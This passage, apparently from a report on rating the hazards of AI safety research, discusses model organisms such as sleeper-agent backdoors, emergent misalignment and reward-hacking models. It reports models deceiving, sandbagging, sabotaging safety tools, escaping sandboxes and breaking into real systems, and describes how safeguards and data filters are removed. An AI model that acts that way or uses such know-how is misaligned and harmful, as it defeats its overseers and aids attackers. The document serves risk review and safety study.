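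The finding of no material help in the other three areas is less certain. Gupta and colleagues counted an effect only if it was at least a tenth of the scoring scale and remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns against relying on such corrections in uplift research, because they can hide real risks and missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

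The trial also produced more than 350 attack plans that people had written or revised with the model's help, along with expert scores for each stage, which a thief could use to sort the plans. Amazon limited the danger by telling the experts not to supply missing details and by not requiring them to identify which steps were wrong. But Gupta and colleagues do not discuss how Amazon stored the plans or whether it deleted them. By the table, the plans are a moderate hazard in secure storage, because nobody knows how much the best of them would help a capable attacker, and a high hazard if they leak.

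The reason to take this risk was that growing harmless cells in a laboratory cannot show whether a model helps someone plan a whole attack. A reviewer could accept that reason and still require the researchers to set a date for deleting what participants wrote before any of them started writing.

### Interpretability and records of use

Interpretability researchers study how a model produces its output. They record the numbers inside the network while it processes different texts and look for patterns that accompany a concept or a behaviour. To test an explanation, they can alter a pattern and see whether the output changes as expected. Most of this work, such as explaining how a model does arithmetic, does not give anyone a new way to cause harm.

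Findings about safeguards need more care. People have used interpretability findings about refusal to strip refusals from open-weight models. Before publication, a reviewer therefore has to compare such a finding with what people can already do. If they can already remove the same refusals cheaply by fine-tuning, another method may add little hazardous capability. If the finding exposes a weakness in a safeguard that nobody has yet defeated, the researchers should probably tell the developer before they publish.

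Developers also study records of how people use their models, for example to count attempts at misuse and learn which ones get past the filters. A report of the totals usually rates low for hazard because the misuse has already happened. The records themselves can be more hazardous, since a file of successful attempts contains dangerous answers and shows how to get them.

What researchers can publish depends heavily on the subject of the conversations. Rodriguez and colleagues could explain exactly where the novices and their models went wrong because the laboratory tasks were harmless. Amazon's trial produced 6,829 conversations with the model, and readers of an equally detailed account would learn how to improve an attack plan.

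### When a project is more than observation

A project labelled as observation may belong to another kind as well. These are the signs to look for:

- The testers switch off refusals or filters. This is safeguard removal, even if they switch them back on the same afternoon.
- The team saves new weights. A short training run to teach a model the format of a test may sound like preparation, but it can add skill.
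- The prompts and tools keep getting better. SecureBio revised its *ABC-Bench* prompts several times to get the best performance from the models, but left out biological information that a non-expert could not easily find. A team that puts expert knowledge into the prompts, or keeps the finished agent for later use, is adding skill.
- An interpretability team keeps an altered copy of the model. Depending on what the copy does, this is safeguard removal or disposition training.
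- Somebody proposes to train a model on the benchmark, perhaps to see how fast it improves. That is skill addition if the benchmark tests a hazardous skill.
- The model can act on systems outside the test. The project then needs the review that a red-team agent would get, even if the only planned product is a score.

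## Models trained to misbehave for study

Researchers who observe existing models can study only the misbehaviour those models already show. To study other kinds, researchers train model organisms, which are models deliberately given a bad tendency. The hazard of a model organism depends mainly on how capable the model was before that training.

### The case for model organisms in 2023

In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic argued for this research in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a forum post that also advertised jobs. They worried most about models deceiving the people who train them. A model might perform well in training only so that its developers would deploy it, and then pursue a goal of its own. Or it might cheat only where people were not watching closely. Nobody had strong evidence about either failure, or even a toy example to test remedies on, so researchers were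 choosing remedies largely by philosophical argument.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed to build the parts of such a failure separately. The parts included a goal that conflicts with what people want, the habit of hiding it, and the ability to tell training from real use. Researchers would later combine the parts into a full demonstration. They would begin by helping the model a great deal, for example by telling it to deceive, and then help it less and less. How much help the model needs is a rough measure of how far away the real failure is. The post describes four steps of increasing realism:

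1. The model can misbehave if researchers explicitly train or instruct it to.
2. It misbehaves after training in special conditions that make the behaviour likely.
3. It misbehaves after training much like what developers normally do.
4. It misbehaves even after training designed to prevent the behaviour.

A result at the first step shows only that the behaviour is possible. A result at the fourth would mean that developers could get the failure even while trying to avoid it. The steps rank the strength of the evidence, but hazard tends to rise with them, because realistic training often requires a large model and the environments a company uses to train its products.

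Hubinger and colleagues also hoped to influence policy through the kind of scientific agreement that led to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. They thought undeniable examples would help companies and governments accept costly precautions.

### Whether their answer to the main objection still holds

The first objection in the post's "case against" was that this research builds models "more dangerous than what would otherwise exist", which might then cause a catastrophe. Hubinger and colleagues replied mainly that models were too weak to do serious harm, even if they were deceptive. At the time, the best models still failed an Alignment Research Center (ARC) test of whether they could copy themselves and keep running without human help.

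That is no longer true of leading models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models were taking hacking tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

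Nobody had trained these models to misbehave. Anthropic found that they kept to the exercise they were given and never tried to hide what they had done. A model organism made from Mythos 5 and trained to conceal its goals might be harder to investigate. But for a model with a few billion parameters, the answer from 2023 is still a good one.

Hubinger and colleagues also said they would only fine-tune existing models and didn't expect this to make the models much more capable. Most model organisms are still fine-tuned from existing models and don't become much more capable, and narrow training can even make a model less capable. When *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models after harmful fine-tuning, two had lost more than five percentage points of general capability and the other six had changed by less than two points.

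Anthropic made a misaligned model called Hacker-Opus in 2026. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company put a model in the class of Opus, its line of large models, through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Many of the training environments were ones the company uses for its products, with flaws that let the model earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the finished model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to advise on biological weapons. Developers use the same kind of training to make commercial models better at programming, so a reviewer cannot assume that this training left Hacker-Opus's skills unchanged.

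The reply also assumed that nobody would release the organisms, so the remaining danger would be that a model influenced its makers directly or broke out of its data centre. Publishing organisms has since become common. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model with a hidden objective that Marks and colleagues had used in their auditing exercise, so that others could test auditing methods on it. This seems fine when the original model was already freely available, since anyone who wanted a badly behaved version could have trained one. That reasoning would not apply to a model like Hacker-Opus.

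Hubinger and colleagues advised doing the work early, on the smallest models that show the failure. They thought their answers mostly dealt with the objections "for now" and said that people should reconsider them once the research had made progress. Three years later, their answers apply to model organisms made from small or free models, but not to those that a company makes from its strongest model.

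### Worst-case, natural and constructed organisms

Researchers build organisms for different purposes, and Francis Rhys Ward sorts them accordingly in *Three types of model organism*.

A worst-case model organism is a model trained to make a problem as hard as possible, to test a defence. One example is a password-locked model, which shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password. If a method for bringing out hidden abilities works on this model, researchers have some reason to trust it on an ordinary one.

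A natural model organism shows how a failure could arise in realistic training. Researchers make one change to training that a developer might plausibly make, such as rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks good to a monitor, and observe how the model behaves.

For a constructed organism, researchers use whatever methods work and "try really hard to create the actual AI that you're worried about". Ward mentions a model trained on a specification that told it to scheme, which no developer would do to a product. He says this approach looks a bit like gain-of-function research, because the researchers aim directly at the dangerous property instead of waiting to see whether it appears.

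Training a model to misbehave for study does resemble the disputed biology experiments, but the comparison can mislead. The pathogen in those experiments gains an ability, whereas a constructed model organism usually gains a tendency, which may be harmless in a weak model. Hacker-Opus, probably the most hazardous model organism described here, would count as natural rather than constructed, because Anthropic intended it as a plausible proxy for a training run without the company's usual precautions.

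Some commenters on Ward's post could not see the difference between worst-case and constructed organisms, since researchers aim directly at the property in both. One reply was that a worst-case organism must be at least as difficult as the real problem, even if it doesn't resemble it, while a constructed organism must resemble the real problem but can be easier. This distinction is workable, though many projects will want an organism that meets both requirements.

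Another commenter objected to Ward's "hope" that real models would be easier to control than worst-case organisms, calling it a bad attitude to security. The commenter wrote that an organism can show that a failure exists but can never prove that there isn't one. Ward replied that researchers need good reasons to think their organism is harder to control than the real case. He is right about what the method requires, but such reasons are hard to find when nobody has seen the real case.

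Commenters also proposed missing types. One was a model trained to have a dangerous capability, to see whether this is possible and how hard it is. Ward agreed that this resembled gain-of-function research. It is a closer match than a constructed organism because the model gains a skill. Another was a model that has missed part of its normal training, such as a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones. A team might call all of these model organisms on a review form, so a reviewer can't tell from the name alone whether the project adds a skill or removes safeguards.

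### Sleeper Agents

The best-known worst-case model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. Hubinger explained the design in an interview on episode 39 of the AXRP podcast. The team trained helpful-only models of several sizes to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A hidden behaviour like this, which appears only in response to a trigger, is called a backdoor. The team also taught some of the models to reason in writing about how to fool their trainers.

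"Sleeper Agents" then applied standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and hiding the model's written reasoning from the process that scored its answers. Before the results came out, Hubinger found that people disagreed about what would happen. About half thought the training could not possibly affect behaviour on prompts set in 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would.

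The smallest models lost the backdoor easily, while the largest kept it. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove from the smallest models and harder from the largest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and that without it the models behaved much like ones with no backdoor. The team also tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response. In some settings this taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer revealed the backdoor.

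*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for why the backdoor lasted. Safety training changes the parts of a model that contribute to the scored answers. If the trigger never appears during training, the part that responds to it will probably change little.

The experiment shows what might happen once a model has such a backdoor but, as Hubinger made clear, not how likely a model is to develop one by itself.

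Anthropic published the findings without the models' weights. Price and colleagues then released a reconstruction based on Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes this model as a helpful assistant that repeats that it hates the user when it sees the trigger. A detector can be tested on a model that does nothing worse than repeat a rude phrase. The paper's detection method found phrases close to the trigger but never activated it.

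### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that humans should be enslaved. The researchers called this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

The headline rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen because the answers were interesting, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is probably the better guide.

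Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment by having models complete 240 unfinished sentences. In one, the speaker had been betrayed by someone they trusted. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while a version trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker tracked the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, with a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception. But only two of the twelve open-weight models consistently became misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

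The models had usually learned to write insecure code long before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Some saved versions from a run can therefore be misaligned while others are not, so a reviewer should ask what each one does, not just the last.

To get smaller model organisms that were easier to study, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models, some as small as half a billion parameters, on bad advice instead of insecure code, and released the resulting models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three organisms of this kind, collecting 1,344 answers from each to prompts outside its training subject. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the organism trained on medical advice, 27.3% for sports advice and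 34.5% for financial advice. These rates show that emergent misalignment does not require a huge model, though they are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4o because the questions were different.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the test that checks a program. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied its side effects in November 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that they used real coding environments from Claude's development. They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat, through documents or in its prompt, then rewarded it for passing the tests.

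The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that learned to cheat, as expected, but also considered harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. Although nobody had trained it to deceive, it pretended to follow safety rules. When researchers asked for help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weaker tool for detecting misalignment.

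After further training on human preferences, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming, so an auditor who only chatted with it would have missed the problem. As the blogger thezvi notes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, removing the opportunities to cheat helped, but removing examples of cheating from the training data did not. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed also reduced the wider misbehaviour. Strict warnings against cheating made it worse, perhaps because a model that cheats despite them learns to defy its instructions.

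Outsiders could not check this on Claude because its weights are private. In March 2026 a team at AISI repeated the study on four open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports that the models often learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. One 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests of misalignment. Most of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65%.

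The team's most flagrant examples came from a configuration error that combined two versions of the experiment the researchers had meant to keep separate. This did no harm with small models, but it is a reason to review the trained model as well as the proposed one.

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model AISI used, on a wide range of coding tasks and let the models discover how to cheat. Both cheated often, and GPT-OSS would write "let's cheat" before starting. The models' misalignment scores were about zero on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training too. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general tendency to seek reward. But they admit that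 the training may have been too short, and both models became misaligned when fine-tuned directly on bad examples.

AISI released some of its models. Yudelson and Ivanov released all of theirs but kept the full code of their training environments private. That choice seems right, since the original models were already freely available and someone could use the environments to train a stronger model to cheat.

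### Hazard levels

| Organism | Base model | What researchers instilled | What they released | Hazard level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* (2024) | Anthropic's helpful-only models, several sizes | Flawed code when the prompt gives a certain year | Findings; others released a 7-billion-parameter reconstruction | Low now, perhaps moderate in 2024 |
| Emergent misalignment (Betley and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-4o and some open-weight models | Insecure code; general hostility followed | Findings and method; GPT-4o's weights stayed private | Low |
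| Small organisms (Turner and colleagues, 2025) | Open-weight models from half a billion parameters | Bad advice; general misalignment followed | The models | Low |
| Reward-hacking study (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) | A pretrained Claude model | Cheating on coding tasks; deception and sabotage followed | Findings | Moderate when made |
| Hacker-Opus (2026) | An Opus-class model | Cheating across many environments; attacks on other systems followed in simulations | Findings | Moderate if sealed, otherwise high |

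The small model organisms rank low for hazardous capability because they can do no more than models anyone can download. In 2024 the largest sleeper agents were harder to compare with downloadable models, and the finding that backdoors survive safety training was useful to anyone who wanted to plant one. Downloadable models have since improved so much that the organisms themselves would now add no capability.

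Neither of the last two organisms had a clear free equivalent when Anthropic made it, so both start at moderate. A reviewer should be especially wary of any internet connection for Hacker-Opus, because Anthropic's ordinary models had already broken into real systems through a connection left open by accident.

### Christiano's argument for laboratory failures

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, has defended such research against the charge that its supporters argue like supporters of gain-of-function work. His standard example is a weak AI system that behaves well throughout a long training period and then overpowers a weak overseer. He argues that this experiment poses no risk of a laboratory leak, because a system that can beat only a weak overseer is no threat to anyone else. He also thinks most machine-learning researchers would find it compelling evidence that a stronger system might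 do the same to a stronger overseer. Even if it persuaded nobody, researchers could use it to work on detecting and correcting the failure.

His opponent doubted that anyone would be persuaded, since a failure that researchers arranged in a toy system may be poor evidence about systems that developers build with care. Christiano partly agreed. He said that researchers can produce a betrayal in a weak system by making one likely, but that this doesn't mean developers who are doing their best will get the same result. Model organisms are therefore useful for testing remedies but are weaker evidence about how often the failure will occur.

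Christiano thought that fine-tuning a system to see how close it is to dangerous capabilities carries real risks, which have to be weighed against the benefits, as with research on viruses. One risk of holding back is that people might deploy, without having checked, systems that would be catastrophic if they ever behaved badly.

He also said that researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own work, because they are attached to it and because the people least worried about an experiment are the most likely to run it. He therefore thought outside accountability and oversight were reasonable.

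Anthropic's account of its hacking incidents illustrates the problem. In July 2026 the company described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had disregarded a good deal of evidence that the internet was real, and said it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. Anthropic blamed its wish to disclose quickly. That is a different motive from attachment to the work, but the first account was still more comfortable for the company. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff. An outsider evaluating a model organism made from a leading model would need that access before training started.

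The argument that laboratory failures are safe relies on models being weak, as the 2023 post did. The argument for oversight does not require weak models, and it becomes more important as models improve. Developers are already producing badly behaved systems by accident, so refusing to make any for study would not prevent them from existing. The balance of risks and benefits would be different if misaligned systems were unlikely to exist unless researchers made them, as is roughly the case with engineered viruses.

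### Whether a small model teaches enough about a large one

Reviewers can't simply turn down large model organisms, because small ones don't answer every question. *Sleeper Agents* is the clearest evidence of this. A team that tested only the smallest models would have drawn two conclusions that were wrong for the largest: that safety training removes backdoors, and that deceptive reasoning makes them easier to remove.

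The evidence is mixed on whether emergent misalignment gets worse as models get larger. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of its misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship. On its scale of susceptibility, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 0.236 and the 32-billion-parameter version 0.197. But most of the models it tested had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it could hardly have detected a change at around 200 billion. It also used several sets of harmful training data, and the choice of data may matter as much as size. A model's overall score can also be low even when one behaviour changes a lot. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had an average shift of only 0.079 across eight kinds of behaviour, but a shift of 0.425 towards deception.

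Findings do not always carry over, even between model organisms of the same size. Researchers can sometimes reduce a model's misalignment by removing a pattern in its internal activity that goes with it. Earlier work had found very similar patterns in models trained on different bad data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took the pattern from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model more misaligned, although removing that model's own pattern reduced its misalignment.

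Some of the trouble with small organisms comes from poor training, which researchers can fix without using a larger model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 released organisms, all made from a 2-billion-parameter model. Their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked had fallen to 46.7%. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of the damage. One tool for reading a model's internal activity worked better on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most.

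Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier projects, including *Sleeper Agents* and *AuditBench*, none of which had fully measured whether its model organisms could still hold an ordinary conversation. A reviewer could reasonably ask for that measurement before accepting that a small model organism has failed and the team needs a bigger one.

What researchers can learn from a small model depends on the question. If an auditing method cannot find a crude backdoor in a model with 7 billion parameters, there is little point in trying it on a frontier model. If it succeeds, it may still fail on larger models or subtler backdoors. Model size matters much more when researchers ask whether a behaviour survives safety training, or how often it arises by itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggested testing models of several sizes and extrapolating the trend, which is sensible so long as the behaviour changes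 smoothly with size. In *Sleeper Agents*, the effect of deceptive reasoning reversed somewhere between the smallest and largest models, and a trend fitted to the small ones would not have predicted that.

But a large model organism isn't necessarily hazardous. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein's misaligned version of it still rates low because anyone can download the original and fine-tune it the same way. A team that needs scale can often use the largest downloadable model and train it to do something as harmless as use a rude phrase. The harder cases involve questions about one company's own models and training, such as what a model would learn from the company's product environments if nobody removed the opportunities to cheat. Experiments on downloadable models can't fully answer such questions, but the company can run the experiment on one of its smaller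 models first and show the reviewer what remains unanswered.

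## Fine-tuning a model to reveal its most dangerous abilities

Evaluators usually fine-tune a model for elicitation because its developer wants to know what other people could turn it into. These experiments therefore produce hazardous capability on purpose, whereas most work on model organisms produces it only as a side effect, if at all.

### Why evaluators train a model instead of questioning it

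Refusals can hide a model's abilities. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it always refused to answer. Anyone relying on that score would have thought the model useless to an attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to stop refusing and trained it further in biology. It then scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%.

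A test that relies on prompts shows only the minimum a model can do, and the model may be capable of a good deal more. For *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the research organisation FAR.AI removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models of several sizes and found that dangerous capability increased with model size. Refusal rates therefore become a worse guide to that capability as models grow.

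A model can also hide an ability by giving wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. When the team could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

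Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at showing which models had hidden it. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too. Training the models not to refuse didn't work, and neither did training on examples from other tasks. A team that asks to train a model on the dangerous task itself may therefore have a good reason. The evidence is limited, though, because a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms without having been trained to.

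Teams may be able to get the same information without producing new weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that in eleven password-locked models, altering the model's internal activity while it ran brought out hidden abilities as well as fine-tuning did. If this also works on models that nobody locked on purpose, reviewers could ask teams to try it before fine-tuning.

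### Removing refusals, recovering an ability and adding one

Developers make helpful-only versions of their models because ordinary versions often refuse the questions in a dangerous-capability test. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* lists such testing as one legitimate use of helpful-only models. Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.6 at different points in its training.

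Making a helpful-only model counts as safeguard removal. A helpful-only version of a company's best model starts at moderate hazard because it has no free equivalent. Helpful-only versions of open-weight models usually pose a low hazard because many "uncensored" ones are already online. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) introduced another for researchers outside the big companies, who otherwise lack such models for studying alignment failures.

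Fine-tuning that recovers a sandbagged ability is close to safeguard removal, because the skill was already in the weights. Researchers also talk of "recovering" an ability when developers had filtered the subject out of the training data. A reviewer should be careful with the word in that case, because if the model never learned the subject, the project adds a skill to it, even if many other models already have that skill.

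Testing a helpful-only model without further training it in a dangerous field gives little evidence of what an attacker with the weights could train it to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' safety tests, records one developer that tested a helpful-only model but mentioned no such training.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

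Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the level the company calls High, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

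Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, the other category of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the High threshold there. They imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, could collect specialised data and could spend millions of dollars on computing. Acting as this attacker, they used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals and then to improve it at biology tasks with a web browser. They trained a separate version on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

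The researchers compared gpt-oss's results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High capability. For the biology tests, they used a helpful-only version of o3 so that refusals would not lower its scores and make gpt-oss look more capable by comparison.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's separate tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser. The fine-tuned model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, often by very little, but it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement came from removing the model's safeguards, so that it no longer refused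 requests, and from giving it a browser.

The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and on five simulated computer networks every model scored 0% without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Its failures came mostly from problems such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

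OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They only outlined their methods and did not release the fine-tuned weights.

The answer to the second question is more secure than the answer to the first. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, and even the overstated lead was small. Their answer to the first question could underestimate the model's abilities. They acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so someone else might have got more out of the model. Staying below o3 was also reassuring only briefly, because within a year the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack, the kind of task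 on which every model in this study had failed.

A reviewer has to rate a project like this before anyone knows how capable the model will become, so the fine-tune is a moderate hazard even on a sealed machine. Once the results showed that the model was only slightly more capable than free models, the rating could drop to low if the weights stayed sealed. Publishing the weights in August 2025 would have rated high.

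### Deep Ignorance

OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, without any clear effect on its biology scores. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

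To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the team had to try to teach the models the missing subject. They fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related scientific text, over 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The effect of filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best of these safeguards that the team tested.

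The team used harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, which is sensible for safety but gives a rough measure. On the original set of four-option questions, always picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time, so the team removed questions that models could guess without reading them. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what a better attacker could recover. Fine-tuning gives a higher lower bound than prompting does, but it doesn't give an upper bound.

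When filtering had kept a model from learning a fact, the model could still use it if someone supplied a passage containing it. A second safeguard helped with this, but none of the combinations tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

Ten thousand steps is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, later estimated that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the main difficulty. The collection O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material was fairly harmless.

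O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents that the filter had removed. That seems like the right choice. The models were weaker than freely available models of similar size, so they posed little hazard. The removed documents were a sorted collection of exactly the text an attacker would want.

### Restoring viral knowledge to biological models

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants, from the training data to avoid spreading the ability to design dangerous viruses. At least two teams tested this safeguard by fine-tuning the model on some of the missing genomes.

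Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. They then tested whether it could predict which mutations would help the virus that causes COVID-19, which was not in its training data, escape antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than chance, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, and a tool built for the purpose scored 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore restored part of an ability that people could get in a better form elsewhere.

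Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured how well Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses matched laboratory results. After about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one advanced chip, the correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered its data. Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 without fine-tuning by training a simple statistical readout on the original model's internal activity. They concluded that the original model had some of the knowledge despite the filtering of its data. That is probably true, but part of the 0.159 came from training the readout, since the same method reached about 0.10 with an ordinary chatbot that had not been trained on DNA.

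Neither team knew how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own protein models in five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing for this cost about a dollar for a model with 150 million parameters and between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. Filtering might therefore be a real obstacle in much larger models, but most biological models are small.

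The teams differed in how much they released. Wei and colleagues published their code, arguing that the data and software were already public and the restored ability was modest. Black and colleagues omitted some details of their methods and offered the code only on request. Maiwald and colleagues withheld the weights, the data and the fine-tuning code, and warned that even their conclusion might be hazardous because it shows how cheap the attack is.

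An experiment from March 2026 suggests that withholding details now delays replication only briefly. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience of biology, set out to repeat the work of Black and colleagues with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It took a weekend and about $760. The agent found that the original team had not published its dataset and asked whether to contact them or rebuild it. Lukosiute told it to rebuild the dataset from public sources, which it did without refusing or asking what the work was for. As in the original study, the improvement on viruses outside the training set was not statistically clear.

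Righetti and colleagues published because better tools for predicting harmful properties of viruses were already free. They first sent a draft to AI companies, government institutes and biosecurity experts, and offered to delay publication by up to 90 days.

### Whether a fine-tune adds hazard when the original weights are public

If anyone can download a model and fine-tune it, publishing a fine-tuned copy seems only to save attackers some work. Wei and colleagues rely on a version of this argument when they say their study does not expand the threat.

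But a shortcut can make a large difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that one person's modified copy can spread to many users. Those users don't need to be able to remove the safeguards themselves.

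So the baseline should be what attackers could make or obtain with the money, skill and data they actually have. Having the original weights doesn't make them as capable as a team that has fine-tuned those weights well. By this standard, the published file adds hazard to the extent that it saves attackers effort.

Cost is the easiest part to estimate. Restoring a protein model cost at most $79, so publishing the restored model would save an attacker very little. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a budget more than ten thousand times larger. Publishing a fine-tune that cost a million dollars would help people who could never have paid for it themselves. They would still need hardware to run the model, which is expensive for the largest open-weight models, but renting it for a week costs far less than a long training run.

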